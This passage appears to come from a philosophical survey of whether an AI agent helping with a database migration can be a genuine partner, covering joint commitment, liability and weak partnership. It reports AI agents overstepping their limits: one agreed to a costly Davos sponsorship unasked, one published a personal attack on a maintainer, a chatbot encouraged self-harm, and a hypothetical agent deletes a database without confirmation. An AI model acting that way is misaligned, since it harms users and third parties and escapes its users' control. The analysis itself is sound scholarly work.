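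Human employees also take orders. If Ruth were Karim's supervisor, she could call off the migration, and we would still say that they had been working on it together. Gilbert's theory allows one partner to make clear at the start that she will agree to end the commitment whenever the other wants to. It also allows people to agree that one of them will decide, within limits, what they are all committed to. Ruth's power to stop the agent is therefore compatible with a joint commitment, though a very lopsided one. Until she calls off the migration, she ought to do her share, such as giving the agent access on time, and the agent could tell her when she is late.

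Karim, however, accepted the arrangement in return for a salary. He can resign, and he can complain to Ruth's manager. If the agent obeys only because its designers made it obey, it hasn't agreed in advance to let Ruth end the commitment, and it has never had the power to object. Designers have good reason not to give it that power, because it may be wrong about what the job requires and a person has to be able to interrupt it. Making the agent more of an equal here would therefore also make it more dangerous.

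Bratman could accept these difficulties and say that they don't rule out a shared intention. His string quartet plays together without obligations, so Ruth and the agent could share an intention if the agent had its half of it. According to *Intuitions about joint commitment*, the dispute over whether joint action essentially involves joint commitment seems to come from clashing intuitions, so anyone without Gilbert's intuitions can accept this reply. But the reply doesn't show that the agent is bound, only that Ruth might have a partner that doesn't owe her anything.

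### Feeling bound to a robot

Michael and Salice focus on the *sense* of commitment, which people can have even when no commitment exists. In their example, adapted from one of Gilbert's, Polly and Pam smoke together on a balcony every afternoon, though they have never agreed to. If Polly doesn't come one day, she may feel that she owes Pam an explanation. She will probably feel this more strongly if they have been meeting for years, and she may also if Pam relies on Polly's lighter or climbs five flights of stairs to get there.

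On their definition, Polly has a sense of commitment to the extent that Pam's expectation motivates her to come. This doesn't depend on whether Polly would say, if asked, that she had an obligation. Michael and Salice compare her to a man who picks up a ball while tidying, sees his dog running towards him, and feels that he now has to play fetch. A robot could have a counterpart of this sense if it gave an action more weight because it registered that a person expected that action.

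*Commitments in Human-Robot Interaction* (Fernandez Castro, Clodic and colleagues, 2019) combines two approaches to describe how a robot might manage commitments. According to the functional approach, commitments reduce uncertainty about whether a partner wants to take part, how the partners will proceed, and whether they both know these things. The normative approach adds that commitments create expectations that people can be blamed for failing to meet. If your friend always orders a beer and today she doesn't, you may be surprised, but you won't blame her as you well might if she failed to give up her seat to an elderly passenger.

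Fernandez Castro and colleagues use the example of Rackham, a robot that guided visitors around a space museum between 2002 and 2005. The real Rackham managed commitments mostly when setting up a tour. In their new design, which they hadn't yet built, it would manage them throughout. It would ask the visitor to follow and keep checking that he did. If he wandered off, it would stop, look back and wait, then approach him and ask whether everything was all right. If Rackham itself went too fast, it would recognise a shout of "Wait for me!", apologise and slow down.

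A robot like this would be a better guide, and Ruth's agent could use the same routine when one of them falls behind. But Fernandez Castro and colleagues also say that the robot's questions would remind the visitor of his obligations *to the robot*, and it isn't obvious that he has any. He might owe the museum some consideration for providing a guide, but if he slips away to look at a rocket, it is hard to see how that wrongs Rackham. Arto Laitinen suggests in a conference abstract that we can have genuine normative expectations of robots without treating these as commitments, and that it would be a category mistake to treat robots fully as persons.

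### Do people stay longer for a robot that tries hard?

Székely and Michael, in *Investing in Commitment*, tested whether a partner's effort makes people feel committed. In their computer game, two players steer a snake towards apples, with one moving it left and right and the other moving it up and down. The apples appear more and more slowly, so each round gets boring, and the participant decides when to end it. Before each round, the partner supposedly had to unlock the game by deciphering a string of distorted letters, which was either short and easy or long and difficult. The partner was always a program, and the deciphering was simulated.

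The table shows how long people kept playing on average in three versions of the experiment, each with 26 participants. In the third version, from Székely, Powell and colleagues' *The Perception of a Robot Partner's Effort Elicits a Sense of Commitment*, participants thought they were playing over the internet with the humanoid robot iCub.

| Who participants thought their partner was | After a difficult puzzle | After an easy puzzle |
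|---|---|---|
| A person they had just met | 85.5 seconds | 78.3 seconds |
| An algorithm | 99.1 seconds | 98.1 seconds |
| iCub | 83.5 seconds | 74.0 seconds |

The difference was statistically significant for the supposed person and for iCub, but not for the algorithm. People had to wait longer for the difficult puzzle in every version, so waiting alone doesn't seem to explain the difference. Participants who solved the puzzles themselves didn't play any longer after a difficult one, so a wish to make the earlier effort worthwhile probably doesn't explain it either.

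These results are some evidence that people can feel committed to a robot, but they don't show that the feeling is strong. The extra time with iCub was less than ten seconds. Székely and colleagues also left out six people who kept playing for unusually long and completed too few rounds within the hour. Comparing the versions is difficult because different people took part in each. Participants played longest with the algorithm, whose effort made no difference to them, so people may keep playing for reasons unrelated to commitment.

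People may respond to changes in a robot's effort more than to the effort itself. In *A humanoid robot's effortful adaptation boosts partners' commitment* (2022), people taught the robot iCub by demonstration and repeated the demonstration when it hadn't understood. They put more effort into repeating it if iCub had been adapting to them, but only if they had first seen it fail to adapt.

Ruth's agent has no body, so it is more like the algorithm than like iCub. On this evidence, she might not feel committed to it no matter how hard it seemed to work. But Ruth talks to her agent all day, while the game allowed no conversation, and Székely and colleagues expect that talking to a robot would strengthen people's commitment. Salice and Michael (2017), in *Joint commitments and group identification*, see a further obstacle to joint commitments in particular, since people would have to identify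 with a group that included the robot.

Designers have reasons to want people to feel committed. Powell and Michael, in *Feeling committed to a robot*, think this feeling could make people more patient when a robot works badly, make them more willing to teach it, and keep them vigilant when it works so well that they get bored. But in the snake game, the feeling came from a fake display of effort. A company could use the same trick to keep Ruth loyal to a bad product by making her feel a one-sided commitment to it.

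### Who is responsible when the plan breaks down?

Another approach is to ask which people must answer for what the agent does, rather than what the agent itself owes. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) proposes a framework for tort law, the law on when someone must compensate another person for a harm. The framework uses Bratman's conditions for shared cooperative activity, such as interlocking plans, mutual responsiveness and common knowledge, to work out where things went wrong.

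Yao holds that current AI agents can't really meet these conditions with people. But agents adjust to feedback, break a goal into steps and keep track of a long task, which creates a "functional illusion" of a shared plan. People then check less and delegate more, as they would with a competent colleague. Harm comes when what the agent is doing no longer matches the plan the person thinks they share.

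In one of Yao's cases, which the *New York Times* reported in March 2026, Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed on his behalf to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He said he couldn't pay that, and eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. The sponsorship was a means to his goal but not part of any plan he had accepted, so Yao concludes that the subplans failed to interlock.

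To classify a harmful step, a court would use the interaction log to answer four questions. Did a person set an overall goal? Does a chain of means and ends connect that goal to the step? Did the agent have permission to take the step? And did it take a high-risk step, such as an irreversible one, without asking for confirmation? Yao then matches each kind of interaction with rules that courts already apply to people.

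| What happened | Example | Human parallel | Who is mainly responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent chose harmful means to the user's goal | The Davos sponsorship | An independent contractor | The developer or deployer, though the user may share the blame for knowingly granting broad powers |
| The user followed the agent's advice | Lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented | A professional who relies on a consultant | The developer if the system hid its uncertainty, the user if they ignored clear warnings |
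| The agent left any plan the user had endorsed | A companion chatbot drifts into encouraging self-harm | An employee who abandons the job for purposes of their own | The developer |

When a person controls every step, as with a calculator, Yao leaves the case to ordinary product law. Other cases are mixed, such as one from February 2026, when a software maintainer reported that a coding agent had published a personal attack on him after he rejected its code. Its operator had let it write a blog but hadn't reviewed the post. Yao would divide this case into stages and assess each separately.

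Yao also proposes a standard that developers would have to meet. Agents should get confirmation before high-risk steps, show how uncertain their advice is, check regularly that they are still pursuing the user's goal, and keep records that nobody can secretly alter.

Suppose Ruth's agent runs out of space and deletes the old database before the copying is complete. The log connects the deletion to her goal, but the agent took an irreversible step without asking her. Under Yao's framework, most of the responsibility would probably fall on the developer or on whoever deployed the agent, which might be Ruth's employer, unless she had knowingly allowed it to delete anything.

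The human parallels don't fully fit AI agents because they involve people who can be held liable themselves. Someone injured by a contractor's careless methods can normally sue the contractor, and an employee who abandons the job to run a private errand can also be liable for what happens on the way. An AI agent can't pay or appear in court, so Yao moves its share of the responsibility to the developer. This is a sensible policy, since the developer could have required confirmation, but the parallels alone don't establish it. They show that the user may not be responsible. The case for making the developer responsible has to come from product law.

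Yao admits that nobody has yet tested the framework against real court decisions. Users may also habitually click through confirmations, and the developer most likely to face a claim often controls the logs. Yao also distinguishes who is responsible from who pays. Insurance or a compensation fund may have to cover the loss when the responsible party has no money.

### Can liability stand in for commitment?

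One purpose of commitments is to let people rely on each other when their interests change, and legal liability can help serve that purpose. Michael and Salice point out that signing a contract with penalties makes a promise more credible because it becomes expensive to break. Similarly, a developer that had to pay for lost records would have a strong reason to build agents that don't lose them, so Ruth could rely on the agent without supposing that it felt bound. Under California's AB 316, companies and people who developed, modified or used an AI system already can't defend themselves simply by saying that it acted autonomously.

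But tort liability normally requires a harm. If José turns back halfway to the bank and Marta loses nothing, she can still demand an explanation. If Ruth's agent drops the migration without telling her and she finishes it herself in an hour, she may have nothing to sue for, although a colleague who did the same would owe her an explanation.

Liability can also exist without a partnership. The maintainer whom the coding agent attacked had never agreed to do anything with it, but he may still have a claim against whoever is responsible. The obligations Gilbert describes hold only between the parties, who can release each other from them. But Ruth and the developer can't agree between themselves to take away her customers' right to compensation for their lost records.

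The confirmation step in Yao's proposal comes closest to a joint commitment. An agent that needs Ruth's "yes" before it deletes anything can't change the plan alone, which is roughly what Gilbert requires of partners. But the requirement applies only to the agent, since Ruth can change the plan whenever she likes. The developer could also remove the confirmation step in the next version, and would then risk having to pay for any resulting harm.

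If the agent halts at midnight with half the customers in each database, Ruth's employer might eventually recover some money through the law. But the law would not entitle Ruth to tell the agent to get back to work because they had agreed to finish the job together, as she could have told Karim. If she typed that, the agent may well start copying again, but it would also have done so if she had typed "continue".

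## Are there weaker kinds of partnership that machines fit?

Ruth's AI agent would respond to an appeal to their agreement just as it responds to "continue", as one would expect of a tool. But Ruth had to explain date formats to the agent, and it found a fault in her scripts, neither of which happens with a hammer. Several philosophers think the choice between "tool" and "partner" leaves out much of what people now do with machines, and they have proposed weaker kinds of partnership. A useful proposal should explain something about Ruth and her agent that calling the agent a tool doesn't, but it shouldn't be so broad that her spreadsheet also counts as a partner.

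### Four kinds of interaction

*Interacting with Machines* (Schmidt and Loidolt, 2023) distinguishes four kinds of interaction. Three are told apart by whether the machine shares a goal with a person and whether people have fully anticipated what it will do. The fourth depends on what sort of beings the partners are. The names for these kinds are everyday words with special meanings, so "cooperation" here doesn't imply a willingness to help.

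| Kind of interaction | What it requires | Kind of partnership |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination | Each side has its own goal but takes the other's activity into account | Trivial |
| Collaboration | A shared goal, set by the person, and a machine whose possible behaviour people have fully anticipated | Weak |
| Cooperation | A shared goal, set by the person, and a machine that can act in ways nobody anticipated | Weak |
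| Social partnership | Conscious partners who can treat each other as more than a means | Strong |

Even coordination requires a machine that controls something. A hammer and a wind-up toy don't control anything, but an electric toy car programmed to steer in certain ways does, because it has rules it can fail to follow. By this standard, a thermostat also has a little control. It seems to share its owner's goal of a warm room, and its designers anticipated everything it does, so it would count as a collaborator if the two questions were the only test.

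Schmidt and Loidolt can avoid this result because they also require a collaborating machine to recognise what people do as efforts towards the shared goal. If the owner opens a window to let in some air, the thermostat turns up the heating. It doesn't even coordinate with her, since it registers the temperature and not what she is doing. In one of their examples of coordination, by contrast, a virus scanner pauses when the user needs the computer's full capacity.

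A warehouse robot that only stops when a worker crosses its path is coordinating. If it also works out which order she is packing and brings her the next shelf, it is collaborating. If its makers then replace their hand-written rules with a program that learned from millions of deliveries, and the robot starts to take routes nobody predicted, it is cooperating, though the worker may not notice any difference. Ruth's agent is also cooperating, because she set the goal but nobody anticipated how it would find the fault in her script.

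To show what cooperation adds, Schmidt and Loidolt imagine a solar-powered rover on an unknown planet. It keeps taking a winding route through a mountain's shade, and when the scientists on Earth try to steer it into the sun, it warns them that the sunny route is worse. They let it carry on. Months later, they discover energy fields that would have drained the rover on the sunny route. The rover has helped them understand something new about the planet, although in Schmidt and Loidolt's view it understood nothing itself.

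This is a good example of a machine contributing something nobody put into it. But how much a machine can surprise people has little to do with how good a partner it is. Schmidt and Loidolt also describe a face recognition program that learns for itself which features matter. Its methods are opaque, but it is no more aware of what its user is trying to do than the thermostat is. A predictable robot that waits for the worker would be a better partner than an unpredictable one that doesn't.

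Schmidt and Loidolt accept that collaborating and cooperating machines are still tools, so a "weak partner" in their sense is a kind of tool. They are less clear about commitment. In one passage they say these interactions lack joint commitments, but in another they say collaboration requires them. The first claim fits Ruth's agent better, since the agent can't hold her to anything.

Schmidt and Loidolt begin their argument about strong partnership with betrayal. Only a partner can betray us, they argue, because we expect partners not to treat us merely as a means to their own goals. They infer that a social partner must be something we could treat as an end in itself, in Kant's phrase. Whether a machine qualifies depends on what it is, not on how its user feels about it, and they doubt that a machine without consciousness could qualify.

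Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, reaches a similar conclusion about conversation. Almotahari argues that cooperative speakers care about getting things right for each other, which is a form of respect, and that we ought to respect those who respect us. So if language models were cooperative speakers, we would owe them respect. Almotahari holds that we owe them none, and concludes that they aren't cooperative speakers. But anyone who thinks a language model cares about getting things right for Ruth will think she does owe it respect, so the argument is unlikely to persuade them.

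Strong partnership also requires more than acting together does. The members of Bratman's string quartet, who deny that they owe each other anything, might value one another only as a source of good music and still play together. Schmidt and Loidolt's scale has a large gap just below the top. They say we can partner up with children and working animals, but they later reserve strict partnership for "human-like" agents. A sheepdog is clearly more than a tool, but it is hard to say where on the scale they would put it.

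### When one partner supplies most of what is needed

Anna Strasser points out in her 2024 talk on large language models, *What are we doing when we interact with LLMs?*, that philosophers' conditions for joint action are so demanding that they exclude small children and animals as well as machines. She argues that adding a third category between tool use and social interaction wouldn't help much, because it would replace one gap with two. She prefers a scale that runs from mere tool use, through social interaction with machines, animals and infants, to interaction between adults. She isn't enthusiastic about the machines, and told her audience that she doesn't want to have conversations with language models.

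Strasser and Schwitzgebel, in *Quasi-Sociality*, look for something between tool use and proper social interaction. Strasser explains that in a quasi-social interaction, a person uses her social skills and treats the machine in some ways as a social being, and the machine has features that make this more than a metaphor. When Ruth tells her agent about the date formats as she would tell Karim, the agent changes its checks in response, unlike a doll that a child talks to.

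Such interactions may amount to *asymmetric joint actions*, in which the participants don't need equal abilities. Strasser requires only a minimal kind of agency, which doesn't require consciousness or a full set of concepts. The participants must also be able to coordinate, which involves anticipating each other's actions and exchanging information. Joint action also requires some sense of commitment, but in the most minimal case only the human feels it.

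Ruth's agent meets these conditions easily, but a satnav may meet them too. It predicts where the driver is going, gives him directions and recalculates the route when he misses a turn, and he may feel slightly rude when he ignores it. Strasser could accept this and put the satnav near the bottom of her scale. But we would then need to know what moves a machine up the scale, and the comparison with infants suggests that a single scale isn't enough.

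The father in Wilby's cake example has a good reason to treat the plan as equally his daughter's, because doing so helps her become someone who can share it. Ruth doesn't have this reason, since her agent may improve when its maker releases a new model, but not because she treated it as a partner. The comparison between the daughter and the agent therefore fails if it depends on growing into the role.

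Whether an action is joint depends on what each participant contributes at the time, not on what they may later learn to do. Suppose an illness means that a child will never develop beyond the age of two. When she and her father roll a ball back and forth, they are playing together as much as any other father and toddler. Similarly, a sheepdog can herd sheep with a farmer even though it will never learn to plan his week.

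The agent can plan, talk and keep track of a long job, all of which an adult has to do for a toddler. But the toddlers in Warneken's experiment wanted their partner to come back when he stopped, and it is doubtful that the agent wants anything similar. An adult can plan for a child, because a plan works whoever thought of it, but Ruth can't care on the agent's behalf. If only she feels committed, the migration has one committed participant, as it would if she were using a tool.

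*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) describes a similar imbalance in conversation. People who talk to each other track what each has said and is now committed to. The paper argues that in an exchange with a language model, only the human does this, and that the consequences of acting on the model's words fall on the people who endorsed and deployed it. The first claim is debatable for an agent with a plan file, which may record what Ruth agreed to more reliably than she remembers it. The second is harder to dispute. If the migration fails, Ruth may have to explain it to her manager, while the agent will have to explain it only if someone asks.

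Asymmetric joint action explains why Ruth's social skills work on the agent, and it can describe dogs and toddlers, which the four-part scheme can't do well. But it doesn't draw a clear line between acting with a machine and using one. Strasser would say there never was a clear line. Even so, someone who asks whether Ruth has a partner needs to know which abilities the agent has and which it lacks, not just that it falls somewhere between a hammer and a sheepdog.

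### Could the pair be the agent?

*Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* (2025) shifts the question from the machine to the pair. Even if Ruth's AI agent has no intentions of its own, perhaps she and the AI together make up a single agent that does. The paper proposes three criteria for such a hybrid:

- *Goal alignment.* The parts work towards the same goals.
- *Functional complementarity.* Each part contributes what the other lacks. An AI system might find patterns in thousands of scans while a doctor considers the patient's circumstances.
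- *Stable interactivity.* The parts keep adjusting to each other reliably. For example, a radiologist learns how to read an AI system's confidence levels, and her feedback improves the system.

None of these requires the machine to be conscious. The best reason to study the human and machine as a pair is that the pair may behave in ways we can't explain by looking at either one alone. In one of the paper's examples, a hiring committee uses AI software that gives some groups lower ratings. The members gradually stop questioning the ratings, and the committee ends up discriminating more than people judging by themselves would have. The paper recommends redesigning how the people and the software work together, because correcting only one of them wouldn't be enough.

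This is sensible advice, but it doesn't show that the committee and its software form an agent, because a driver and an icy road can also produce a result that neither would produce alone.

The usual objection to such criteria is that they are too permissive, a problem known as "cognitive bloat". Suppose a scholar uses a search engine and Wikipedia all day while she writes a paper. They serve her goal, they contain information she doesn't have, and she has relied on them for years. If that is enough, her mind includes a company's servers, and almost everyone with a phone is part of a hybrid agent.

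The paper replies that a contribution is part of a system's thinking, and not just an aid to it, only if the system can't do without the contribution or separate it from the rest of its information processing. The human's and the machine's thinking must merge through constant two-way feedback, which the paper calls *strong equivalence*. A machine that only matches a person's results has *weak equivalence*.

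This reply excludes the search engine, but it also excludes medical diagnosis, which the paper uses to illustrate complementarity. Diagnosis lacks strong equivalence because the AI can't understand a patient's emotions and background as a doctor can. More seriously, the standard excludes ordinary human partners. Ruth and Karim clearly act together, but they would fail the test because each could finish the migration with a different colleague and their thinking never merges.

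A defender of the criteria could answer that people often act together without forming a single agent, so Ruth and Karim were never supposed to meet them. That seems right, but our question is whether Ruth has a partner, and failing the criteria doesn't show that she lacks one.

Passing them wouldn't show that she has one, either. The paper describes the human body as a single agent made of cells that aren't agents. It contrasts this with hybrids, in which the human remains an agent and keeps control of the goals. So Ruth isn't like a cell, but her AI agent might be.

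### Extending the human's own action

In *4E cognition and the coevolution of human–AI interaction*, Noller (2025) treats AI as part of what the human does. "4E" refers to the view that thinking is embodied, embedded in surroundings, enacted through activity, and extended into tools. Someone doing long division on paper, for example, calculates partly by writing the figures down. Noller thinks language models can also become part of people's thinking and acting, though unlike paper, they respond. He calls this an "extension relation" and intends it to replace the views of AI as an independent agent and as a mere tool.

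This explains how the agent changes Ruth, which the other proposals mostly neglect. She may have decided to move the whole database in a week only because she had the agent, and she may stop thinking of the migration as a job that needs a second person. Noller can describe these changes without attributing autonomy to the machine.

Noller also says that responsibility has to concern the human and the AI together, but the Davos case raises a problem for this account. An agent agreed to an expensive sponsorship while its user slept. If the agent was extending the user's action, then it seems that the user agreed to the sponsorship, just as if he had signed the form himself. But he had never accepted such a plan. Noller wants us to judge how well human purposes and AI performance fit together, so he could say that the user and the agent were badly connected. We would then need to know how good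 the fit must be before what the agent does counts as the user's own action. That threshold is close to the line between acting through a machine and leaving it to act by itself, which the account was supposed to make less important.

Noller takes seriously several critics who think writers on extended minds are too optimistic. Aagaard objects to the assumption that people and their technology work well together, which he calls a "dogma of harmony", because a device can lead its owner to act against her better judgment. Haraldsen adds that many digital systems serve the interests of the companies that make them. Suppose Ruth's agent recommends keeping both databases for another year, and its maker earns money from the storage. If she follows the advice without thinking, it is unclear whether the agent has extended her action or the company's.

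A pencil doesn't raise this problem, so Noller is right that AI isn't just another tool. But an extension isn't a partner, because there is no second party. On this account, Ruth with her agent is more like Ruth with pencil and paper than like Ruth with Karim, and when the agent writes "we", the word could refer only to her.

### Having someone who can say why

Zhang and Varshney, in *Conceptualizing Agency*, start with Ruth's ability to explain what she is doing. They follow Anscombe, for whom an action is intentional if we can sensibly ask the person "Why?" and she can answer without observing herself first. In their example, a man sketching a robot knows why his pencil is moving. If he has an AI tool draw the robot's arm, he gets a better drawing but knows less about what he is doing. When someone asks about the shading, he may only be able to say that this is how the tool did it.

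Human partners also do things we can't explain ourselves. Zhang and Varshney deal with this using an account of group action from Laurence, another philosopher influenced by Anscombe. On this account, somebody in the group must know what it is trying to do, and each member's actions must make sense as part of that, but members can leave some of the explaining to others. A sailor hauling a rope in a storm may not know why the ship is changing course, but he can refer anyone who asks to the captain, and he is still sailing the ship with her.

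Zhang and Varshney add that these arrangements depend on the relationship, and borrow four types from the anthropologist Alan Fiske: authority, exchange, close sharing, and equal give and take. People move between them all the time, as when the captain gives orders in a storm and asks for ideas when it is over. Zhang and Varshney call intention understood through such changing relationships *relational intention*. They cite research by Tschopp and others suggesting that people often relate to AI through authority, with the AI deferring to them.

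Laurence's conditions don't obviously exclude Ruth's agent from being a junior member of the crew, since Ruth knows what the migration is for and each of the agent's steps makes sense as part of it. But Zhang and Varshney also require partners to be conscious of each other as conscious beings, a condition they take from the philosopher Sebastian Rödl. They hold that a machine does not meet this condition, however well it models people's minds. They therefore recommend that AI remain a tool, preferably one that helps people work with each other.

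Zhang and Varshney's proposal distinguishes acting with a machine from using one more sharply than the others do, and it allows nothing in between. The distinction depends on their claim about consciousness, not on the ability to give reasons, and they acknowledge that the claim needs a stronger theoretical basis.

Their point about reasons is useful even without it. Suppose Ruth's manager asks why the customer table is now in two parts. Ruth can refer the manager to whoever split it, Karim or the agent. The agent will answer fluently, but the important question is whether it gives the reason it split the table or only one that sounds good afterwards. People sometimes invent reasons too, so Karim's answer isn't beyond doubt. But researchers could check the agent's answer by running the job again without the supposed reason and seeing whether it still splits the table.
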